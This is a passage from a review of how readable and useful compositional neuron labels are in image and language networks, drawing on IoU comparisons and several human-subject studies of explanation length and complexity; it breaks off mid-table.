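| Linear Explanations, class labels | 1 | 0.179 | 0.270 |
| Linear Explanations, class labels | 4.4 and 2.0 on average | 0.292 | 0.324 |

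INVERT, which builds formulas from the class names of an image dataset, gives the cleanest comparison of formula lengths. Going from one concept to three raises the correlation by 25% on ResNet-50 but lowers it by 18% on ViT-B-16. Oikarinen and colleagues do not explain the drop, which is unlikely to be due to chance because the stated uncertainties are at most 0.004.

INVERT, however, chooses its formulas by AUC (the area under the ROC curve) rather than IoU, and the version of AUC it maximises failed the Missing Labels Test. The drop therefore shows that a longer formula can predict a unit less well under a score that the search did not maximise. It does not show that formulas chosen by IoU would get worse with length.

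Network Dissection and compositional formulas both maximise IoU. Here, labels with three concepts score higher than labels with one on both networks, but the gain on ResNet-50 is only 13%. La Rosa and colleagues found a gain of about 60% in IoU itself on ResNet-18. The comparison is rough because the networks differ and because Oikarinen and colleagues cite a later version of Network Dissection that uses a segmentation model. Both methods also score low overall, probably because Broden lacks the animal species that these two networks learned to recognise. They were at a further disadvantage on ViT-B-16 because they need a grid of activations, and the units there produce a single number per image. INVERT doesn't need a grid, so this cannot explain its drop.

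With clustered formulas, a 15-concept label covers all five activation ranges, but on ResNet-50 it scores only 0.011 higher than a three-concept formula for the top range alone. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the 15-concept labels on fewer than half of the units, so the small difference is less certain.

Linear Explanations, which describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, improve with length on both networks. But on ViT-B-16 their single-concept labels already score 0.270, more than twice the score of any logical formula. Which concept the method chooses and how it fits that concept to the activations matter more here than the number of concepts. For single-concept labels, a crowdsourced study by the same researchers broadly supported SigLIP's ranking of the methods. The study did not include longer labels, so SigLIP is the only evidence for their scores.

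## What makes an explanation harder to read

A label with ten concepts takes longer to read than one with three, but labels of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty. Some connectors take more effort than others, and nested brackets are hard to follow. Difficulty also depends on whether the concepts are related. Researchers have studied these difficulties mostly with logical rules and lists of concepts, and their results only partly apply to neuron labels.

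### The number of concepts

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied how many concepts people can work with. They recruited 125 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed each person ten photographs along with explanations of how an image network sorts photographs into scenes. The explanations were weighted lists of concepts. For example, one list for the class "bedroom" gives "bed" a weight of +4.2 and "sofa" −1.3.

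Participants marked each concept as present or absent in the photograph. The interface added up the weights for four possible classes, and participants then chose the class they thought the network had predicted. Separate groups worked with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and a fourth group saw example images instead.

| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Share of present concepts recognised | Correct predictions |
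|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | – | 60.0% |

With more concepts, people took longer overall and overlooked more of what was in the photograph. But they spent less time on each concept, 1.4 seconds with 32 concepts compared with 2.2 seconds with eight, so rushing may partly explain why they overlooked more.

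Prediction accuracy was highest with eight concepts, but only by 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points, with standard deviations of 22 to 27 points. With about 30 people in each group, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The figures also don't measure how well people combine concepts in their heads. For the concept groups, the interface calculated a total for each class from the participants' marks, and Ramaswamy and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the class with the highest total was the right one.

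Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32 concepts, based on the falling recognition rate and participants' stated preferences. They told participants what share of the network's predictions could be explained with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and asked which version they would choose. About 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% chose 64. No participant worked with more than 32 concepts, so it is unknown whether people do worse beyond that number. The study also provides little evidence on whether a neuron label should have three concepts or ten, because the shortest lists participants worked with had eight.

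Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tested shorter explanations in the form of decision sets, which are lists of if-then rules. The rules stated which meals or medicines suited an imaginary alien in a given situation, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. One rule, for instance, recommended certain groups of food if the alien was calm, or if it was nodding and the weather was sunny. Participants had three kinds of task:

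- choose a recommendation that fits the rules
- check a recommendation that somebody else has made
- decide whether the answer would change if one of the facts were different

Lage and colleagues ran six experiments, testing three kinds of complexity in each of the two settings. They recruited 900 people through Mechanical Turk and kept the 367 who passed a set of practice questions and took no more than five minutes on any question.

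In the experiments on size, the decision sets had two, five or ten rules, and each rule recommended two or five things. Each extra rule added 1.0 to 1.2 seconds to the response time, and each extra recommendation added 1.6 to 2.4 seconds. People therefore took eight or nine seconds longer with ten rules than with two. Lage and colleagues write that these effects were statistically significant only for meals, but the exact p-values in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a technical report on the same experiments, indicate the opposite. For the number of rules, p is 0.00001 with medicines and 0.003 with meals, and only the first is significant after correction for the number of tests.

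Neither the number of rules nor their length significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think any difficulty showed up as extra time instead, because they had told participants to put accuracy before speed. A small loss of accuracy is still possible. In the medicine experiment, they estimated that going from two recommendations per rule to five would lower a person's accuracy from 90% to about 86%, although this effect was not significant after correction. The kind of question affected accuracy much more. In the experiments on size, the odds of answering correctly were at most a quarter as high for questions about a changed fact as for choosing a recommendation.

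Short explanations can also be preferable for reasons unrelated to readability. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) looked for minimal sets of concepts that determine an image network's prediction. They erased concepts from the network's internal representation and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. Sets of one or two concepts applied to a larger share of images than sets of three or more, and they concluded that searching for large sets was unnecessary. They did not test the sets on people. Their conclusion doesn't extend to most neuron labels, because the concepts in a set act as if joined by AND, so a larger set tends to fit fewer images. Neuron labels consist mostly of OR terms, which make a label apply more widely.

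### Connectors and Boolean complexity

The length of a formula can be misleading, because a long formula may have a much shorter equivalent. The Boolean complexity of a concept is the length of the shortest formula that expresses it, where each mention of a basic concept counts as one. For example, this formula has a length of seven:

(river AND NOT blue) OR (lake AND NOT blue) OR (river AND lake AND NOT blue)

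Any location that fits the third bracket also fits the first, so the third bracket is redundant. Removing it leaves a length of four:

(river AND NOT blue) OR (lake AND NOT blue)

"NOT blue" applies to both sides and needs to appear only once:

(river OR lake) AND NOT blue

The resulting formula has a length of three. It cannot be shorter, because each of the three concepts affects where the formula applies.

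Some combinations are complex even though they involve few concepts. "River OR blue" has a complexity of two. "River or blue, but not both" has a complexity of four, because writing it out uses each concept twice: (river AND NOT blue) OR (blue AND NOT river).

Jacob Feldman reported in 2000 that Boolean complexity correlates with how people learn concepts. Lage and colleagues infer from this that people will take longer to process more logically complex rules. The inference is plausible, but learning a concept is a different task from reading a formula that is already written.

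Boolean complexity also adds little to length as a measure of how hard a neuron label is to read. If each concept in a label appears once and affects when the label applies, as is typical of the labels that Mu and Andreas print, the Boolean complexity is the number of concepts, so it cannot explain why two such labels of the same length differ in difficulty.

The connectors themselves can affect how hard a label is to read. A reader can combine "table AND white" into a single image of a white table, while "table OR sink" leaves two separate images. Combining properties still takes some effort. A 1972 experiment by Gottwald and Garner, cited by Lage and colleagues, found that people classify objects more slowly when they have to consider two properties instead of one. An OR list is quick to check against a photograph, however, because one match is enough. When Lage and colleagues designed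 their experiments, they noticed that people could quickly scan the conditions of a rule for relevant terms but had to read the recommendations in full. A neuron label works like a condition, so a long OR list may be easier to apply than to summarise.

An exclusion such as "AND NOT railing" is informative only together with the rest of the label. Unit 106 of ResNet-18 has a ten-concept label that lists a bullring, a tennis court and other sports grounds, then excludes football fields and railings. A reader may not see why a label for sports grounds mentions railings. It probably excludes them because scene concepts such as "bullring" cover the whole photograph, including any railings around the arena, where the unit is inactive.

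Negation can apply to a single concept or to a whole group. "A AND NOT B AND NOT C" means the same as "A AND NOT (B OR C)" and has the same number of concepts, but the second form negates a connective. Booth and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, tested whether such differences affect readers. They generated explanations of how software agents behave in highway driving, emergency triage and the hand game chopsticks, and translated them into eight logical forms. Participants answered 60 questions about what an agent would do in a given situation, and the researchers recorded their accuracy, speed and confidence.

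Comprehension depended significantly on the domain, the size of the formula and whether it contained negated connectives. Booth and colleagues had predicted that "nor" would cause no difficulty, since it is a familiar English word, whereas English has no single word for "not both". They had also predicted that an OR of ANDs would be the easiest form, because many researchers assume that it is easy to interpret, but it was not significantly easier than the others.

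Beam search applies NOT only to single concepts, so its labels don't contain negated connectives. But a reader who shortens the exclusions for unit 106 to "neither football fields nor railings" introduces one.

### Nesting

Two five-concept labels from Mu and Andreas's language network show how much labels of the same length can vary in how hard they are to read. The network compares two sentences, and the small numbers in the table indicate which one contains the word.

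| Unit | Label | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | eating₂ OR sitting₂ OR sleeping₂ OR sits₂ AND (NOT sits₁) | 0.239 |
| 870 | ((((NOT man₂) AND man₁) OR eating₂) AND (NOT woman₁)) OR dancing₂ | 0.123 |

The label for unit 15 is easy to put into words: the second sentence mentions eating, sitting or sleeping, and the first does not contain "sits". The label for unit 870 is much harder to paraphrase, and it also has the lower IoU. The simplest way to apply it is to start with the outermost concept and work inwards:

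1. If the second sentence contains "dancing", the label applies.
2. Otherwise, if the first sentence contains "woman", it does not apply.
3. Otherwise, if the second sentence contains "eating", it applies.
4. Otherwise, it applies only if the first sentence contains "man" and the second does not.

This procedure works for every formula that beam search builds, because each round adds one new concept to the whole existing formula. The last concept added can therefore settle the answer before the reader considers the others. A reader who goes from left to right has to remember an intermediate result and revise it several times.

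The labels for units 15 and 870 both have a Boolean complexity of five, but the connector changes once in the first and three times in the second. A reader can take a run of OR terms as a simple list, while each change of connector adds a step. The number of changes might therefore be a better guide to difficulty than the number of concepts, but Mu and Andreas did not time anyone reading either label.

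Missing brackets can also make a label ambiguous, as with "AND (NOT sits₁)" in the label for unit 15. By the usual convention in logic, AND binds more tightly than OR, so the exclusion would apply only to "sits₂". If the formula is read in the order the search built it, the exclusion applies to all four words. The two readings give different results for a pair whose first sentence contains "sits" and whose second contains "eating".

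Mu and Andreas add short captions to these labels, "sitting only in hypothesis" for unit 15 (the hypothesis is the second sentence) and "gender-sensitive" for unit 870. The captions are much easier to read, but the first leaves out eating and sleeping, and the second leaves out eating and dancing.

The evidence that nesting itself makes an explanation harder to read is mixed. Booth and colleagues tested some logical forms that allow nesting and some that do not, and found that such formal properties did not strongly predict comprehension. Layout may have helped, since their participants saw the explanations as indented lists, whereas Mu and Andreas print each formula as continuous text with brackets.

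Lage and colleagues found a larger effect when they varied the number of "cognitive chunks", combinations of conditions that a rule uses as a unit. Each additional chunk added about six seconds to the response time, so a decision set with five chunks took about 24 seconds longer than one with a single chunk. Repeating a condition in another rule added one or two seconds, which was not statistically significant. Accuracy did not change significantly in either case.

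Lage and colleagues also tested whether it helps to name each chunk, define it once and use the name in the rules. People were faster when the rule contained the full combination, by 13 seconds with medicines and 8 seconds with meals, although the researchers had expected the names to save time. They suggest that the separate definitions made the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather work through one long line than two short ones.

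Mu and Andreas's formulas for the language network can include a similar abbreviation, the operator NEIGHBORS. It stands for any of the five words closest in meaning to a given word, as measured by a standard set of word vectors. It shortens the formula, but a reader has to know or guess which five words it covers. Lage and colleagues' result gives reason to doubt that such abbreviations save time, though they left the question of whether a more familiar concept would change the outcome to future studies.

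### Concepts that don't seem to belong together

Familiar concepts can make a long list easier to remember. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory, but that one item can be a familiar group of smaller ones. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember until the reader recognises them as CIA, FBI and NSA.

A neuron label is easier to read when a familiar phrase can summarize its concepts. The ten-concept label for unit 106 lists eight places, including a volleyball court, a baseball field and a badminton court, and Mu and Andreas summarize it as sports fields other than football fields. No everyday phrase covers the ice rink, windmill, fire escape and seven other concepts in the label for unit 16, so a reader has to remember each one separately.

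However, a summary is not equivalent to the label. For example, "sports fields other than football fields" omits the exclusion of railings. Mu and Andreas report an IoU of 0.17 for the ten-concept formula but do not report one for their summary.

Words that seem unrelated can still describe related images. Of the 128 units that Mu and Andreas inspected, they judged 88 (69%) to have a meaningful combination of concepts and 40 (31%) to be polysemantic, but for 28 of the 88, the images are related and the words are not. To a reader who has only the words, those 28 labels look much like the labels of the 40 polysemantic units. A reader who concluded that all 68 units were polysemantic would be wrong about 28 of them (41%), by Mu and Andreas's judgement. Mu and Andreas shortened the labels in their published examples to three concepts for clarity, so they evidently found ten too many for illustration.

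The label for the vertical-rails unit, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", is one of the 28. Broden has no marks for vertical rails, so the search picked marked objects that overlap with the unit's active locations, presumably because photographs of these objects show upright bars or similar shapes. IoU depends only on the locations, so the score doesn't depend on whether the words make sense together. This was the most accurate label the search could find with the available words, but it doesn't name the feature that the three objects share.

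The lack of a term for vertical rails probably makes the label less accurate as well. The label covers the whole cradle, including the bedding, and leaves out rails on any object it doesn't list. If the unit does respond to vertical rails, it should also be active on an iron gate, which a reader could not predict from the label. Mu and Andreas could not compare their interpretation's IoU with the label's because they had no annotations for vertical rails.

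The choice of probing dataset can change a label entirely. Ramaswamy and colleagues used Network Dissection to label 123 units of a ResNet-18 network twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal, which are both image collections in Broden. Sixty of the units received very different labels. Unit 239 was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal, and unit 257 was labelled "tent" with ADE20k and "bus" with Pascal. The label from one collection usually scored less than 0.04 on the other, which suggests that most of these units do not respond to both concepts. An odd word in a label may therefore be due more to the available photographs than to the unit.

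A list of unrelated words can also be a sign that the network relies on something irrelevant. For correctly classified ships, one set that Canizales and colleagues found was "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". They used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to classify concepts as relevant or irrelevant to a prediction, and they take irrelevant ones as evidence that the network uses features that merely tend to occur with the right answer. A reader cannot tell from the list alone whether the unit is polysemantic, the vocabulary lacks a word or the network has learned a coincidence. Looking at the images that activate the unit can help distinguish these cases.

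### From rules and lists to neuron labels

To apply a neuron label to a photograph, a reader has to recognise the concepts and then combine them as the formula requires. Lage and colleagues tested only the second step, since they stated all the facts in words. Ramaswamy and colleagues' interface combined the concepts for people, so their study mainly tested recognition.

Mistakes in recognising concepts can by themselves cause many wrong predictions. Ramaswamy and colleagues used only photographs for which marking every concept correctly would lead to the network's prediction. With eight concepts, participants' marks led to that prediction only 64.8% of the time, so mistakes in recognising concepts lowered accuracy by about 35 percentage points. Readers of neuron labels may well make similar mistakes with concepts such as "dinette" or "batters box".

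Neuron labels are also often wrong, whereas the rules in Lage and colleagues' experiments were correct by definition. An easier label can reduce readers' mistakes in applying it, but even someone who recognises every concept and applies the formula perfectly will make many false predictions if the label's precision is only 18%.

The participants also differed from typical readers of neuron labels. Lage and colleagues excluded more than half of the people they recruited, mostly for failing the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already handle logical rules reasonably well. Researchers who work with neural networks may be faster still. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect expertise to make little difference to how well people recognise concepts, but they think developers looking for faults might accept a more complicated explanation if it is more accurate.

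The finding that longer explanations take more time probably holds for neuron labels too, although the number of seconds per concept probably differs. There is less evidence about lists of unrelated concepts. None of the three experiments varied whether the concepts were related, and the best evidence that this matters for neuron labels is still Mu and Andreas's own inspection.

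## What it means for an explanation to help a person

A label takes effort to read, and its benefit depends on what a person can do after reading it. Researchers use the word "interpretability" for several different benefits. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define it as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. They complain that most evaluations rely on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it".

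### Five ways a label can be good

A person can like a label, judge that it matches the unit, predict activations with it, construct an input that activates the unit, or use it for a further task such as finding a fault in the network. The examples in this table are invented:

| What the person does | How to measure it | Example for the label "sports fields" |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the label | Ratings, or a choice between two labels | Finds it clearer than a list of ten places |
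| Judges that it matches | Ratings of the label next to images that activate the unit | Agrees that the images show sports fields |
| Predicts activations | Share of correct predictions on new images | Expects the unit to be active on a tennis court |
| Constructs an input | The unit's activation on that input | Pastes a tennis court into a photograph of a car park |
| Completes a further task | Success at the task | Works out why the network mistakes a lawn for a stadium |

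An explanation that helps a person with one task may not help with another. People may agree that "animal" matches a unit for dogs, but will then wrongly expect it to respond to cats. If a unit responds to five concepts, a person who knows only one can construct an input that activates it, but would not predict its responses to the other four. Even a label that predicts a unit's activations perfectly will not help a person find the cause of a network's mistake if the unit played no part in it.

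Doshi-Velez and Kim use the term "forward simulation" for predicting a model's output from an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, a person works out how the input would have to change to produce a different output, which is close to constructing an input for a unit. Doshi-Velez and Kim class both as human-grounded evaluation, in which people do simplified tasks. Application-grounded evaluation tests people on the real task, for example by checking whether they find more errors. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal measure instead of people.

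IoU is a measure of this last kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such measures most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of explanation. Mu and Andreas treat a higher IoU as a sign of a better explanation, but they did not run such an experiment.

A label's usefulness is how much better a person performs a stated task with the label than without it. The comparison matters because some tasks are easy without any label. A person who always answered "inactive" would be right on about 95% of Harth's images. A fair test needs roughly equal numbers of active and inactive images, or separate counts of the two kinds of mistake. It should also limit or record the time taken, since a label that helps a person who has an hour may not help someone who has ten seconds.

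### Convincing labels and accurate ones

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on reasons the model never used, which may be worse than having no explanation.

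They argue that people's opinions of an explanation can measure only its plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation's faithfulness would not need it. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, likewise warn that plausibility and faithfulness do not necessarily go together. When an explanation looks odd, people cannot tell whether the method that produced it has failed or the model is flawed.

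A neuron label is a claim about which inputs activate a unit, so researchers can check it against recorded activations without asking for anyone's opinion. This check doesn't show why the unit responds to those inputs or what the network does with the unit's output.

An explanation can improve a person's performance at a task without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random words as the reasons for its decision, picking meaningful words when the decision is right and punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better choices by trusting the decisions with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the system's reasoning. A neuron label could be useful by accident in the same way. If a network often failed on photographs of lakes, the label "water" could help a person anticipate its failures even if the unit did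 not respond to water.

Accuracy has two parts, which Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) call soundness and completeness in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* Soundness is how much of the explanation is true of the system, and completeness is how much of the system the explanation describes. For neuron labels, the closest measures are precision for soundness and recall for completeness. Adding an OR term makes a label more complete, and adding an exclusion makes it sounder.

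Users may also infer incorrect information that an incomplete explanation does not state, as Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) point out in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*. For example, most readers would probably take the label "bullring" to rule out tennis courts, although it does not.

### Ratings and performance

Asking people whether an explanation helped them is much easier than testing them, but their answers can be a poor indication of how well they perform. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested this with reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn to collect rewards by trial and error. They trained agents to play the arcade game Ms. Pacman with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly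 as possible. A hundred people tried to identify an agent's goal from an explanation of its behaviour. Each person answered four questions for each of four types of explanation, and random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Ease rating (1–5) | Understanding rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
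| Text and chart of expected rewards | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Heat map of influential parts of the screen | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

People said they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but with the description they did little better than chance. They rated the chart of expected rewards lowest, although it had the second-highest accuracy. That accuracy came mainly from one goal. Only the agent that tried to lose a life had negative rewards, so people could identify its goal from the minus sign. For the other three goals, accuracy with the chart was close to chance.

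Towers and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and the ratings of ease or understanding, and only a weak one between accuracy and people's confidence in individual answers. With the video, accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. With the next-action description, only 21% of the 48 "very confident" answers were correct. Confidence therefore helped indicate which answers were correct for the explanation that worked best, but people had no way of knowing which explanation that was.

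The researchers acknowledge that they asked only four questions per explanation, that some participants found the instructions confusing, and that they did not check whether people were paying attention. The study was also about the goals of whole agents, and reading a neuron label is a different task. The lesson for neuron labels is that a high clarity rating cannot replace a test of what people can do with a label.

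In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), 32 people read about the data behind a property recommendation system and then wrote a critique of the system. They preferred summaries to detailed explanations, but those who read summaries did not write better critiques. Each of the four groups had only about eight people, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### The argument from length to usefulness

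Harth's remark that a formula of ten concepts may be less useful than one of three depends on a chain of claims:

1. Allowing more concepts raises the score of the best label.
2. A longer label takes more effort to read.
3. Beyond some length, the extra effort outweighs the extra information.
4. The label with the highest score is therefore not necessarily the most useful.

The claim about scores is the most secure, because raising the length limit can never lower the best available IoU. But a higher IoU does not always help a reader make better predictions, as the fall in INVERT's correlation scores on ViT-B-16 showed.

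Experiments with rules and concept lists give good support to the claim about effort, since people took longer as the explanations grew. But a short text can also take effort to interpret. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment on notices that tell readers how a news article was produced with AI. One-line notices led to longer fixations and more eye movements, while detailed notices added no measurable burden. Neither self-reported workload nor pupil size differed between the versions. Interviews suggested that readers of the one-line notices were trying to work out what AI had done. A vague one-word label might have a similar effect, but a detailed notice in ordinary prose is much easier to read than a formula with ten concepts and nested brackets.

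The weakest part of the argument is the claim that effort eventually outweighs information. Effort and information have no common unit, so the point at which one outweighs the other depends on the task. Suppose a ten-concept label takes ten seconds longer to read than a three-concept one. The extra time is negligible for a researcher who spends an afternoon on one unit, but it adds up to about 85 minutes for someone skimming the labels of all 512 units in a layer. Doshi-Velez and Kim make a similar distinction between decisions at a hospital bedside, which leave little time for an explanation, and scientific work, where people may be willing to study one for hours. They also suggest that experts may prefer a larger explanation that confirms what they know.

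Kulesza and colleagues looked for a point of overload and did not find one. They gave 17 people without a background in computer science up to eight personal song recommendations, along with paper explanations of how the recommender worked. After each song, they asked why the system had chosen it. The score for a person's understanding was the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones, rescaled to run from 0 to 10. There were four versions of the explanations:

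| Soundness | Completeness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four highest scores |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly among the lowest scores |
| High | Low | Among the lowest scores |
| Low | High | Second-highest average score |

People understood most with the fullest version, although the researchers had expected it to overwhelm them and the medium version to offer the best balance. Completeness seemed to help more than soundness did. The sounder explanations described the recommender's real decision procedure, which combined 100 decision trees, and their readers expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as other readers. Readers of the complete but simplified version rated the benefit most favourably against the effort, but they trusted the explanations least.

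If this carries over to neuron labels, adding the missing places to a label would be worth some loss of precision. But each group had only four or five people, and the more complete explanations included more kinds of information, such as a flowchart of the whole process. That is a larger gain than adding a seventh kind of room to a list of six.

Presentation also seems to matter. In the study of property recommendations, people who saw detailed explanations all at once did not consistently write better critiques than people who saw summaries. People who could open the details step by step wrote the best critiques of any group, and they reported about the same workload as people who saw summaries. Explanations can therefore overload people, but this may depend more on layout than on the amount of information.

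A label with a higher IoU can help a person less even if it takes no effort to read, because IoU counts locations and the person's task may depend on something else. For example, the best single concept for Mu and Andreas's unit 32 is "red", with an IoU of 0.045. With three concepts, the label becomes "fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring", and the IoU rises to 0.058. The ten-concept label adds a throne room, a telephone booth and a big top, among others, and reaches 0.069. Mu and Andreas call the unit "red things", which is closest to the label with the lowest score.

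If they are right, the label with the lowest score comes closest to what the unit responds to. Someone who reads "red" would expect the unit to activate on a red car, while someone who reads the three-concept label would have to guess what a fire station and a boxing ring have in common. The longer labels may still predict activations better within the probing dataset, perhaps because the unit ignores many small red objects. Reading only the start of the longer label doesn't help, because "red" is no longer there.

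### Unit 106

Unit 106 of the same network is the best case for longer labels. Network Dissection labels it "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rises to 0.12 with a three-concept label and 0.17 with a ten-concept label. If the neuron mask and the label mask were equally large, they would share about 10%, 21% and 29% of their locations, respectively. The longer labels add other sports grounds, which led Mu and Andreas to describe the unit as a detector of sports fields other than football fields.

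The label "Bullring" is easy to read, but it would mislead almost anyone who used it. Someone using it to predict the unit's activations would miss tennis courts, baseball fields and volleyball courts. Someone looking for faults in the network might suspect that it had learned something about bullfighting. The short label saves a few seconds of reading but gives a wrong idea of the unit, so it seems less useful than the longer one.

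The long label also made a better short one possible. "Sports fields, except football fields" takes about as long to read as a formula of two or three concepts and conveys most of what the ten-concept formula does. The search could not have returned this phrase, presumably because Broden has no general concept for sports fields, so a person had to recognise the pattern in the list. Only one person has to do this for everyone else to be able to read the summary. On this view, a ten-concept formula is meant for an analyst to work from, and its readability matters little as long as the analyst can summarise it.

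Similarly, the single-concept label for Unit 22 is "river", with an IoU of 0.035. The three-concept label, "river OR bridge OR rope bridge", has an IoU of 0.066. Mu and Andreas named the unit "bridges, possibly over water". Someone who read only the short label would expect the unit to activate on water and might not think of bridges.

These cases show that a shorter label is not always more useful, but it is less clear from them whether ten concepts are better than three. For unit 22, three concepts were enough to include bridges, and the other seven include a gulch, a sandbar and a mountain path, which obscure the pattern again. For unit 106, three sports grounds would already suggest the general idea. The ten-concept label adds more examples and the exception for football fields.

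Mu and Andreas could also see the images that activated each unit, so they had more than the formula to draw on when they wrote the summary. They did not ask anyone to predict the activations of unit 106 from the short label, the long label or their own phrase. It is reasonable to conclude from reading the long formula that it reveals more, but they did not measure whether it helps readers.

### Changing predictions by hand

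Mu and Andreas picked units that contribute strongly to a particular prediction, read their labels, and used the labels to edit an image or sentence by hand so that it would activate or suppress the units. They call the results "copy-paste" adversarial examples because many of the edits involve pasting an object into a photograph. This tests whether a label lets a person construct an input, and whether it also helps them find a network's weaknesses.

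| Original input | Edit | Prediction before | Prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a corridor | Paste in an igloo | corridor | clean room |
| Photograph of a street | Paste in a cradle | street | fire escape |
| Photograph of a forest path | Paste in laundry machines | forest path | viaduct |
| "The ladies are cooking." | "Nobody but the ladies are cooking." | entailment | contradiction |
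| "5 women sit around a table." | Add "near a couch" | entailment | contradiction |

The last two examples come from the language network, where "entailment" means that the second sentence follows from the first. In both, the correct answer after the edit was "neutral". In two further examples, the edit changed the correct answer but not the network's prediction. One involved unit 15, which responds to words such as "sitting" in the second sentence. The first sentence described a woman reaching into a golf hole, which contradicts the second sentence, "A blond woman is sitting down". When Mu and Andreas removed the part about reaching, the sentences no longer contradicted each other, but the network still predicted a contradiction.

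If the object pasted into an image was too small, the original prediction usually stayed the same. The igloo worked fairly reliably across sizes and positions, but the cradle was less reliable. The igloo did not work on the other networks, but turning the water in a swimming hole blue changed the predictions of several.

The cradle is surprising because it is the odd word in "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", the label of the vertical-rails unit. If this was the unit targeted, the list was hard to summarise but still good enough for constructing an input, because it named an object to paste. "Vertical rails" would describe the unit better, but a person would then have to think of an object that has them.

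Mu and Andreas used labels of three concepts for the images and up to five for the sentences. They describe short explanations as "already useful" for the language network, even though longer ones score higher. Most of the edits needed only part of a label. Adding "nobody" used one of the four concepts in unit 39's label, and the other three, which exclude "hair", adverbs and "'s", played no obvious part. The blue water edit is an exception because it depended on the exclusion of blue, which had raised the IoU by only 0.01. The amount a concept adds to the score is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness for an edit.

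The experiment lacks the comparison needed to test whether the labels are useful. Mu and Andreas published successful examples without a success rate, and no one attempted the same edits with a shorter label or none at all. Some edits might have been possible without labels. Earlier researchers had found that "nobody" is strongly associated with contradictions in the training data, so someone who knew their work could have tried the word without looking at any unit. A changed prediction also doesn't prove that the targeted unit caused it, because pasting an igloo into an image affects many other units. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their labels as causal proof.

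"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" also compares each unit's IoU with how often the network's predictions were correct when the unit was active. This comparison could help find faulty units without anyone reading a label. In the image network, units with a higher IoU tended to be active when predictions were correct (r = 0.31), and the correlation grew stronger as formulas got longer. In the language network, a higher IoU went with more mistakes (r = −0.60 with three concepts), probably because a unit that a simple rule describes well is relying on a shortcut. Allowing longer formulas weakened this correlation, which made IoU less useful as a warning sign.

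## What people did with neuron labels in user studies

In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, Biagio La Rosa and Leilani Gilpin asked 100 people to rate neuron labels. For a network that identifies bird species, the labels with the lowest IoU were rated highest on one of the three questions. The wording of that question probably explains much of the disagreement.

### Ratings for a bird network

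La Rosa and Gilpin compared three ways of labelling units. All three search for the formula of up to three concepts with the highest IoU, but they take their concept marks from different sources:

- marks that people made by hand in ADE20k, one of the collections in Broden
- marks from a closed-vocabulary model, which recognises only what it learned from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday objects
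- marks from an open-vocabulary model, which looks for any concept the user types in

For the bird network, they gave their own open-vocabulary method a list of species, colours, shapes and body parts, along with the ADE20k concepts. They had no hand-made marks for the bird photographs, so they ran the first method on ADE20k's photographs. This gave units in the bird network labels such as "pool table".

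The recruits came from Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and had experience of evaluating AI systems. Each answered 30 questions, and La Rosa and Gilpin discarded the answers of three people who finished in less than ten minutes. A question showed a label next to several images in which only some regions were visible, namely those where the unit's activation was in the highest of five ranges. Participants rated how many of the label's concepts met a criterion, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). There were three criteria:

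- Alignment: the concept appears in at least some of the visible regions.
- Precision: the concept is as specific as what the regions show. This is not the same as precision in the sense of a label's share of hits.
- Relevance: the concept helps to tell the network's classes apart.

These are the average ratings for the bird network, next to the average IoU for the highest activation range:

| Source of marks | IoU | Alignment | Precision | Relevance |
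|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human marks (ADE20k photographs) | 0.052 | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
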